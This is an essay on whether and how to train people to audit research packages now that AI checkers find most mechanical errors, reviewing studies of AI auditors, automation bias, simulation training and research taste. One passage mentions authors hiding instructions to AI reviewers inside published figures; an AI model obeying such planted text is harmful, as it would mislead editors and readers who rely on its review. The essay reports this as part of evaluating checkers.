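Errors that nobody planted seem to be harder for AI checkers to find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (May 2026) tested checkers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Even with eight attempts at each paper, the checkers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that didn't match the corrections, though some of these may have been real mistakes that the authors never noticed. The gap isn't due only to the difference between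 natural and planted errors, because the study predates the 99% result and a subtle error in a proof may be harder to find than a wrong regression.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* comes closer to the work of checking a research package. It reports three studies of scientific work that Zhaohe Dong ran in November 2026, fixing the hypotheses and rules for each in advance. All three used an AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two compared it with ordinary programs that apply fixed rules.

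The study of results used 74 small calculations, each in a clean and a faulty version. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the log disagreed. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong number. The rule-based program checked whether each number in the report matched its source, so it found all 49 disagreements but none of the 25 consistent errors. The AI auditor found 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

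The data study used short tables from physical science, 140 of them clean and 140 with a planted fault. The rule-based program found 92 of the faults and the AI auditor found 65. Together they caught 112, because each found some that the other missed. In one table, the AI auditor flagged an average radius that was impossible for the three atoms, because the value was in the wrong unit. But it missed every table where the values to be predicted had been shuffled, and every table with duplicated rows, which a short program can detect quickly.

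The AI auditor did worst on scientific code. It read each program eight times, and Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading found a serious fault. The auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones. Many programs were meant to carry out only one step of a larger problem, and the auditor sometimes faulted them for not solving all of it. When Dong changed the instructions to name the step, false alarms fell to 36.0% and detection fell to 72.8%. Overall, d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.0. Rewriting a checker's instructions can therefore change its results a great deal, even when the model stays the same.

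Checkers also do better when they can run the code. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, describes twelve weeks in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that agents that recomputed headline findings from saved files reproduced every claim they tested. Agents that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly described the limitation. The text-only agents couldn't tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

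In the same experiment, a guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. A checker's severity label is therefore only a rough guide to what to look at first.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues took a more cautious approach to numbers that agents report for the wrong run. Their checker is an ordinary program that searches the agent's result files for each number, then scores how well the surrounding words identify that result. It also searches for slightly different numbers to test how easily a match could occur by chance. The checker certified about 23% of the claims it examined. People labelled 85 of the certified claims and judged 78 of them (92%) to be traceable to the right source.

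A claim that the program doesn't certify may still be correct. In the two labelled samples, people could trace 57% and 72% of the uncertified claims. An AI model given the same evidence confirmed more of the traceable numbers, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. A research group could use the program to remove a quarter of the numbers from a checker's list, as long as nobody treats the remaining numbers as wrong.

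### Is it still worth training people to find errors?

Training people to find this kind of error may no longer be worth much. In the trial of *BMJ* reviewers, training helped them find perhaps half an error more out of nine. Switching from the best checker of February 2026 to the best one in July cut the misses on CRED from one in six to one in a hundred. A trainee who spends a month learning to compare reported numbers with logs will still be slower than a program and probably miss more errors.

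The other conclusion is that people still have to settle disputed alarms, judge how well the checker works, and look for problems that no list of errors covers. These tasks need some knowledge of errors but less searching.

AI checkers already raise a large number of alarms. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied AI to 4,452 packages of code and data from economics papers, and the AI flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles. An expert spending an hour on each article would need about two working years. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist about 100 papers accepted by leading journals. Several AI models, with a human reviewing the serious findings, flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

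The quality of an AI checker's alarms can vary a lot. In November 2026, a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how astrophysicist Paul Torrey assessed a few of them. The first alarm disputed a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's objection relied heavily on a single calibration method, which astrophysicists generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Someone without that background could have checked the arithmetic and still accepted the alarm.

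Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had the opposite experience in mathematics. AI flagged mistakes in five of a few dozen papers, and the mistakes in all five were real. One of the five was a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and long had doubts about. Neither case gives a reliable precision figure, because the numbers are small and both experts looked at papers in areas they knew. But a mathematical proof either works or doesn't, whereas the astrophysics alarm depended on what counts as good agreement with observations.

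To judge a checker, readers need to know what it examined. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication in which the theorem stated in Lean, a proof-checking language, differed from the one in the paper. When the two differ, a computer can confirm the Lean proof without confirming the published claim. Torres also mentions authors who hid instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' second AI judge passed twice as many papers as the first, so "passed the AI check" means little unless the reader knows which checker was used and which rules it followed.

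Dong also tested auditors on problems that no list covers, using ordinary programs that had hidden tests. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 defective programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the instructions did not settle what the program should do in the case that failed. That figure is uncertain because the raters were models and one of them had helped to run the study. Still, an auditor cannot check a program against a requirement that was never written down, so someone has to ask what the requirement should have been.

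The 936 agents had a similar weakness when they interpreted results. Maier reports that among 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded server as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The numbers matched the logs, so a checker had to ask what had produced them to find the mistake.

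AI checkers may eventually take over any of these tasks. The criticisms that the guest editor turned into programs were also disputed alarms, and running the programs settled them. Checkers will probably take over factual disputes, such as whether two datasets overlap, before disputes about whether an analysis suits the question. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) proposes that journals divide the work this way. AI would first confirm that the main results reproduce, then show referees the few analysis choices that change the conclusion. The referees would decide which choices were appropriate.

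Organisers should therefore give trainees less practice at searching for mechanical mistakes and more at judging designs, interpretations and the AI checkers' alarms. Dropping the searching entirely would be risky, because trainees need to have found a few data leaks themselves to know whether an alarm about one is plausible. But this argument is based on how the task works, and no experiment has compared people who practised searching with people who only practised judging alarms.

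### Following a checker that is wrong

People who work with a good checker may stop checking the work themselves. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) studied this with 24 participants who ran a simulated process-control system. When something broke, an automatic aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could verify the diagnosis by looking up system readings, and the researchers recorded how much of the necessary information each participant looked at. During training, some participants saw the aid fail, while the others were only told that it might.

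Participants often accepted the aid's diagnosis without looking at enough information to verify it. The clearest result was that those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail, though still not completely. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment was too small to show how many wrong decisions the training would prevent.

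*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the physicians, the advice was sound in all six cases. For the others, it contained deliberate errors in three. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

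Every physician had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether those given flawed advice did worse than they would have done without AI. It shows that physicians could still be misled after 20 hours of instruction. The course may have been poor, or general instruction may protect people less well than practice on wrong answers. Bahner and colleagues' result favours the second explanation, but the two studies differ too much to settle the question.

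Trainees who use AI from the start may also never learn the subject well enough to judge the AI's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

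In the AI group, people who handed the coding or debugging to the assistant generally scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations, or made sure they understood the code they received, scored 65% or more. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested or more able. The quiz also came right after a short task, and the study did not follow anyone for months. Even so, the AI group lagged furthest behind in debugging, which is the part of programming most like an audit.

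### Three stages of practice

These results suggest that trainees should first work without a checker, then with one, and finally with one that is sometimes wrong. Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole.

The unaided stage is meant to teach trainees what a sound package and each main kind of flaw look like, so eight or ten audits may be enough. Banning AI completely would be simplest. A softer rule could let trainees ask an assistant to explain a function or a statistical term, but not to look for errors.

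For the second stage, the organiser runs a checker on each package in advance and saves its report. Giving every trainee the same report makes their results comparable, and lets the organiser include each alarm in the answer key. Trainees spend the first 20 minutes without the report and write down what they would examine. They then decide whether each alarm is real, whether it matters, and what test would settle it. For the invented probe experiment, in which the test questions leaked into the training data, the answers might look like this:

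| Alarm in the report | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings of the same question are in both the training and test sets | Keep each question's wordings together and retrain the probe | Real, and it changes the conclusion: accuracy falls from 94% to 71% |
| The test set is too small | Calculate how far chance could move a score based on 400 answers | Not serious: about two points either way |
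| An axis label is misspelt | Look at the figure | Real but harmless |

For the third stage, the organiser has to edit some of the checker's reports, because its natural mistakes are too rare to rely on. If half of the packages contain one flaw and the checker finds 99% of the flaws, it will miss about one flaw in every 200 packages. At 90 minutes per package, a trainee would work for about 300 hours to see one miss.

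For the probe, the edited report might leave out the first alarm and add the sentence "No data leakage: no row is in both the training and test sets." The sentence is true, but it is based on the same row comparison that misled Daniel. To find the flaw, a trainee has to ask what the check compared instead of accepting "no data leakage" and moving on. In another package, the report could wrongly claim that a sound experiment has a leak, citing a line of code that looks suspicious but does no harm. In a third, it could flag the right line but misstate its effect.

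The checker's reports shouldn't be wrong too often. If half of them mislead, trainees will learn to ignore the checker, which would be a bad habit when it finds nearly every error. An organiser could start with a wrong report in one package out of three, so that every trainee soon sees one, then make them rarer. The organiser should tell trainees that the reports can be wrong, but not how often.

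The organiser should score packages with right reports separately from those with wrong reports. If nine reports in ten are right, a trainee who accepts every report will score 90% overall despite getting all the wrong ones incorrect. The organiser can also calculate d′ for alarms instead of packages, using the shares of real and false alarms that the trainee accepts.

The trainee's score with the checker can also be compared with the checker's score alone. If it is no higher, the trainee isn't adding anything on that kind of package, and the organiser should move on to harder ones. Queen and colleagues compared people with and without a checker, but that comparison can't show whether people add anything to the checker's work, because the whole advantage may come from the checker.

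Some exercises should contain nothing that an AI checker could usefully report. The organiser could give trainees an experiment whose code, logs and paper all agree, and ask what else could explain the result. The server errors that agents mistook for a collapse would make a good example. Another exercise could present two defensible analyses with different conclusions and ask trainees to choose one and explain why. Experts would have to supply the answer key, as they do for the design questions in a blind review.

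### Letting agents make the packages

An AI agent can also plant a flaw in a sound experiment, rerun everything, update the paper and draft the answer key much faster than a person could. It can then build the same kind of flaw into an experiment on a different subject, to give trainees a second attempt or to replace a package whose answers have leaked. The organiser still has to do the checks that any planted flaw needs, including comparing the results with and without it.

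Clean items need at least as much attention. Dong's AI auditor flagged 12 of the 74 results that were supposed to be clean. Dong read every alarm and found that 8 were correct, because building the items had introduced small defects such as a wrong unit. An organiser who skipped that step would have recorded 12 false alarms instead of 4. Large, well-known test sets have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken.

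Having another agent approve the packages helps but is not enough. Maier notes that agents built on the same families of models shared blind spots. Torres describes a protein-design team that assigned one agent to review the others' work. This helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. The organiser should at least use a checker from a different company than the agent that built the package, and have a person check the answer key against the files.

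Packages that the checker seems to fail on are candidates for the third stage, but they are also the most likely to have a wrong answer key, so a person should rerun each one before a trainee sees it. Suppose an agent builds 100 packages, and the planted "flaw" is harmless in five of them, about the same share as in Mahmud's hardware modules. A checker that finds 99% of the real flaws will miss about one of the other 95. If it also correctly passes the five harmless ones, it will seem to have missed six flaws, and the answer key will be wrong for five of those six.

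## Can exercises replace years of running experiments?

Suppose an agent reports that a small language model learns better from less data. The agent rated every training example for quality, deleted the worst quarter, and saw the model's accuracy rise from 62% to 68%. Checking this claim takes several kinds of judgement, and exercises may teach some of them better than others.

### Four parts of judgement

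The most basic part is spotting errors in how the experiment was run. The checker confirms that both models trained for the same number of steps and were evaluated on the same test, and that the 68% comes from the run the paper describes.

The checker also has to know whether a six-point gain is surprising enough to distrust. Someone who has trained many such models may remember that changes to the data usually moved accuracy by a point or less, and would check this result much more carefully than a gain of half a point. A newcomer won't find the normal range in the agent's files.

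The checker then has to choose the next test. Training again with new seeds would show whether the gain was luck. Deleting a *random* quarter of the examples would be more decisive. If accuracy still rises to 68%, the quality ratings didn't cause the gain, and the model may have improved because it saw the remaining examples more often. If accuracy stays at 62%, the ratings probably matter.

Research taste covers the wider question of whether the finding is worth anyone's time. It might not be if every large laboratory already filters its data this way.

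A newcomer could become good at finding execution errors in a month and still have no idea what to test next, so exercises might replace experience for only part of a checker's work.

### Time on the job doesn't guarantee skill

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security holes in a small web application with seven known holes of three common types. Nobody found all seven, and more experience didn't necessarily make a developer more accurate. Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more ones that didn't exist, which suggests that they differed partly in how readily they called something a hole.

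Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience, and finding a security hole is different from finding a flaw in an experiment. But the result is consistent with a review of research on expert performance, in which Harwell and Southwick call it a misconception that reputation or experience is enough to identify an expert.

The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, files were less likely to have security holes after release if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed such holes. This is a correlation, and those reviewers may have been better to begin with. But they had seen real mistakes and their fixes, much as a trainee does in an audit with an answer key.

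People also miss some errors because they aren't looking for them. When 150 people reviewed code in an online experiment, asking them to focus on security made them far more likely to find a vulnerability, and adding a checklist didn't help significantly more. Novices using the COBPeer checklist caught far more omissions than journals' usual reviewers, but they too knew what to look for. To show that a course taught something, an organiser should compare it with a one-sentence reminder as well as with no course.

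Exercises can show a researcher years' worth of rare errors in a few weeks. Suppose a researcher looks closely at one finished experiment a week, and one in twenty has a serious flaw. They will see two or three flawed experiments a year, so seeing ten would take about four years. Twenty practice audits of 90 minutes each, half of them on flawed experiments, would present ten flaws in 30 hours, with an answer for each.

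Teachers can sometimes pass on knowledge that experts struggle to put into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and drew out a set of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a course for new staff.

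Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but not whether it made new nurses better at recognising infections. Still, somebody could interview experienced researchers in the same way about results they distrusted, asking what they noticed first and what they would have expected to see instead.

### Nurses who trained on simulated patients

The best evidence that practice can substitute for experience comes from nursing. In *The NCSBN National Simulation Study*, Hayden, Smiley and colleagues (2014) followed students at ten American nursing schools from their first clinical course in 2011 to graduation in 2013, and then through six months of work. They randomly assigned them to three groups. One group spent at most 10% of its clinical hours in simulation, while the others spent 25% and 50%. In the simulations, students looked after computerised manikins or actors, then discussed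 the session with a trained member of staff.

Among the 666 students who finished, Hayden and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in nursing knowledge, instructors' ratings of competence, or pass rates on the licensing exam. Managers' ratings after six weeks, three months and six months of work were also similar. The simulated hours weren't unusually intense, since a student often played the nurse only once a day, for 15 to 30 minutes, and watched other students the rest of the time.

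The trial has some weaknesses. It did not blind instructors or managers to which group each person had been in. Graduates had to forward the survey to their own managers, and weaker graduates may not have done so. More students dropped out of the 50% group than out of the other groups.

The groups did differ in at least one way at work. Among the 298 graduates who said whether they had worked as a charge nurse, who runs a shift, 21% of the control group had done so, compared with 13% of the 25% group and 5% of the 50% group. The gap could be due to chance, since there were so many comparisons, or to where the graduates found jobs. Employers could also have noticed something that the rating forms missed. At graduation, the 50% group rated their own competence higher than the other groups rated theirs, although their instructors saw no difference.

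Research may be harder to simulate than nursing, even if simulation worked as well in the trial as it seems to have. Every student in the trial spent at least half of their clinical hours with real patients, so it can't show how someone trained only on simulations would do. The students were also preparing for a beginner's job, while someone who wants to skip years of research hopes to reach the level of an experienced researcher.

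Nurses largely agree on what good care looks like. When Hayden and colleagues planned the simulations, 255 educators suggested conditions and ideas students should meet, and staff from the ten schools narrowed these down for each course. A survey of researchers could produce a similar list of execution errors, but it could hardly produce a list of the right next experiments, because nobody yet knows the answer to an open question. Agents' mistakes also change with each new model, while the signs of an infection stay much the same.

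Finally, staff at the nursing schools practised leading the discussions, and experienced instructors assessed them before the trial began. Hayden and colleagues believe this preparation was essential to the result. An organiser who only hands out an answer key can't expect the same success.

### Which judgements can people learn from feedback?

Klein had studied experts with good instincts, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals who were often wrong. They agreed that skilled intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. They also agreed that people's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is right.

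An audit can meet these conditions for execution errors. A leak between training and test data leaves similar traces in many experiments, and learners can check their findings against the answer key the same day. The skill is therefore learnable, although the *BMJ* trial of reviewer training showed that a course isn't guaranteed to work.

Knowing what to distrust also depends on knowing how large an effect each kind of change tends to have. An organiser could ask trainees to predict the results of 50 finished experiments before seeing them, as in the prediction step of a blind review. At two minutes each, this would take under two hours. Trainees would learn roughly how much a new filter or a longer training run usually changes a score. But the lesson would apply only to experiments like the ones in the set, and only until methods changed.

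Choosing the next test is harder to practise, because somebody has to run the test before the trainee can learn anything. With a small experiment, the organiser can run six possible follow-ups in advance and let the trainee see the results of any two. In the data-filtering example, a trainee who chose to run two more seeds might get 68% both times and still not know why. One who chose to delete a random quarter of the examples would find out whether the quality ratings mattered.

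However, the menu of six options gives trainees part of the answer, because in real research they would have to come up with the options themselves. Agents in the shadow evaluations had the most trouble when all their ideas had failed and they needed a new one, and trainees can't practise coming up with ideas by choosing from a list.

Feedback on research taste is slow, and a project's outcome also depends on luck, competitors and the skill of whoever did the work. A bug can make a promising idea fail, for example, or a poor idea can succeed because a larger model came out.

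Feedback can also be fast but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A senior researcher who talks people out of every project that seems dull gets similarly misleading feedback, because the abandoned projects never produce anything and so the advice always looks right.

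Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are usually expert in only some of their tasks. They call this fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard figures such as the money customers owe, but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Similarly, a trainee could become excellent at tracing numbers through logs and then feel just as confident judging an experiment's design, which they have never practised.

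### Does practice matter much in professional work?

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies that recorded people's practice and performance. Practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games and 21% in music, but less than 1% in professions. It also accounted for more of the differences in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%). Checking an unfamiliar experiment seems closer to the unpredictable activities.

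The figure for professions is only weak evidence against exercises, because it comes from seven results covering 321 people and doesn't measure how much practice improves a person's performance. Suppose every trainee on a course does 30 hours of audits and doubles their detection rate. Practice will explain none of the differences between them, because they all did the same amount.

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that many of the 88 studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice. They kept only the results that met stricter criteria and estimated that practice accounted for 29% of the differences, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurements. These figures combine several fields, so they don't establish how much practice matters in professions.

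Ericsson and Harwell use "naive practice" to mean simply doing an activity, such as one's job, and distinguish it from practice aimed at improving a particular skill. To the extent that studies of professions counted ordinary work as practice, the low figure is evidence against relying on years of experience rather than against exercises.

### Can someone judge experiments without running them?

Some knowledge seems to come only from doing the work or being around people who do it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Researchers who have run many experiments may have similar knowledge that they have never had a reason to write down, such as a feeling that a training curve is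 too smooth.

However, a person may be able to judge a laser experiment without being able to build the laser. Collins and another sociologist, Robert Evans, later argued that people can learn a field's language well enough to discuss technical questions as its practitioners do, by talking with practitioners for a long time and without doing the work themselves. They call this interactional expertise. If Collins and Evans are right, a checker might not need years of running experiments.

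Collins tested the idea on himself. By 2006, he had spent more than thirty years studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), but he had not done their research himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven technical questions. Nine researchers in the field then tried to tell which set of answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two wrongly chose Collins.

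Collins and his colleagues also ran versions that tested ordinary abilities. Colour-blind people, who hear others talk about colour all their lives, could pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch couldn't pass as people who have it, presumably because they had heard much less talk about what it is like.

These tests measure how well someone talks about a subject, but a checker also has to find errors. Daniel, the invented trainee who missed the leak in the probe experiment, could probably have explained data leakage well. He even searched for a leak, but he compared the wrong things.

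The tests also don't show that interactional expertise is quick to acquire. Collins acquired his by listening to physicists for decades rather than doing physics. If conversation can replace running experiments, newcomers would learn more from sitting in on meetings where researchers argue about their results than from an afternoon of audits.

### How researchers say they learned taste

Nobody seems to have measured how people acquire research taste, so the best evidence is what researchers remember about learning it. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* suggests asking a mentor to rate ideas and paying attention when somebody else tries an idea the learner once had. Researchers think of far more ideas than they can pursue, so learners can compare many of their expectations with the results in other people's papers.

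Olah doesn't present the exercises as a replacement for research. People sometimes try to pick the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work. Olah lists this as a way to fail, and suggests they help with someone else's project or do a short one of their own.

A researcher who mentors newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, similarly compares developing research taste to training a neural network, which needs many varied examples. In this researcher's view, people learn to design experiments fairly quickly because results can arrive within hours or days, but they learn to choose projects much more slowly.

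A learner can get examples faster from a mentor than from running experiments. Before asking the mentor which of two experiments to run, the learner predicts the answer and the mentor's reasons. If the prediction is wrong, the learner restates the mentor's argument in their own words and asks the mentor what is missing from it. The learner can also make predictions about published papers, although these are a biased sample and often contain mistakes.

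Since mentors are scarce, an organiser could record one mentor's answers to 20 decisions from real projects, then have many trainees predict those answers. Trainees would get feedback without taking more of the mentor's time. But they would be learning to agree with that mentor, so their own taste would improve only if the mentor's was good.

Some researchers doubt that mentors help. In replies that Olah collected, Christian Szegedy traced most of his research errors to criticism from mentors he respected. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to established researchers, and joked that this applied to his own advice too. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's point but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and got nowhere are less likely to say so. The same bias affects accounts that praise mentors, and successful researchers can't know how they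 would have turned out with different training.

### Do puzzles prepare people for research?

An exercise can be too far removed from research to be useful. *Rationality Research Report*, a blog post about designing a training programme for people who work on the risks of advanced AI, describes trials of physics puzzles, a puzzle video game and an exercise in finding a bug in a small program without running it. The writer needed 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at the physics puzzles. They had heard of some evidence that such gains carry over to other tasks, but were unimpressed by it.

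The programme aimed to teach general habits, such as asking what the goal is, making several plans, and breaking a hard skill into easier ones. One reader, commenting on the post, argued that such habits are of little use without detailed knowledge of a field. A novice can decide to break a problem into parts, but will see too many possible parts and have no idea which to try. The reader guessed that about 95% of a method for finding the right parts would be specific to the field.

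Another reader, drawing on a book by Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander, defended transfer. The reader argued that people in the discouraging experiments learned the first task only superficially, so they had little to carry over to the next. Experts transfer ideas all the time, as when an economist quickly sees supply and demand in an unfamiliar situation.

These are opinions, but both readers' arguments imply that trainees should practise on research in the field where they will work, and learn it well, instead of hoping that puzzles will make them better at everything. Audits are much closer to that work than a video game is. However, the trainee receives a package with the question already chosen and the experiment finished, and knows that someone may have planted a flaw in it.

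The post also raises the worry of teaching to the test, and calls for other people to write test questions on subjects the programme's designers knew nothing about. Audit organisers could exchange final packages with another research group for the same reason.

### Where exercises stop paying

Pilots can train in a simulator or in an aircraft, and aviation researchers use a transfer ratio to work out how much flying time the simulator saves. For research, the equivalent would be

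transfer ratio = project hours saved / exercise hours

Suppose an organiser sets a standard that trainees have to reach, such as a d′ of 1.5 on packages they have never seen. Trainees who only work on research projects reach it after 1,000 hours. Others do some exercises first and then need fewer project hours. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Exercise hours | Project hours still needed | Hours saved by the latest 100 exercise hours | Ratio for the latest 100 | Ratio for all exercises so far | Total training hours |
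|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| 100 | 700 | 300 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 800 |
| 200 | 640 | 60 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 840 |

The last 100 of the trainee's 200 hours of exercises saved only 60 hours of project work, so the trainee would have reached the standard sooner by stopping at 100. An organiser who calculated only the overall ratio of 1.8 would conclude that all 200 hours were a good use of time and make the course too long.

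If project hours and exercise hours cost the same, the trainee should stop when another hour of exercises saves less than an hour of project work. To find that point, assume that the benefit declines smoothly, with each 100 hours saving a fifth as much as the 100 before. After *x* hours of exercises, the total saving is then

*S*(*x*) = 375 × (1 − 0.2^(*x*/100))

The formula gives savings of 300 hours at *x* = 100 and 360 at *x* = 200, as in the table. Each extra hour of exercises saves about 6.04 × 0.2^(*x*/100) project hours, which falls to 1 at about 112 hours of exercises. However long the trainee continues, the total saving never exceeds 375 hours, so they still need at least 625 hours of projects.

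An hour of exercises and an hour of project work rarely cost the same. If an hour of project work costs twice as much because it uses expensive computing and a supervisor's time, exercises are worth continuing until an extra hour of them saves only half an hour of project work. In this example, that happens after about 155 hours. But somebody has to build the exercises, and a trainee working on a project may discover something useful while learning.

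Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for research, but the nursing trial offers a rough comparison. Its schools replaced up to half of the clinical hours with the same number of simulated hours and saw no measurable loss, which is consistent with a ratio of about 1. The ratio could have been higher, because Hayden and colleagues didn't test whether fewer simulated hours would have been enough.

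A few research groups working together could measure the ratio for execution errors, since they can test trainees on new packages every few months. To measure it for research taste, they would first have to agree on a standard. If the standard were whether the trainees' chosen projects succeeded, the trainees would have years of experience by the time anyone could grade their choices.
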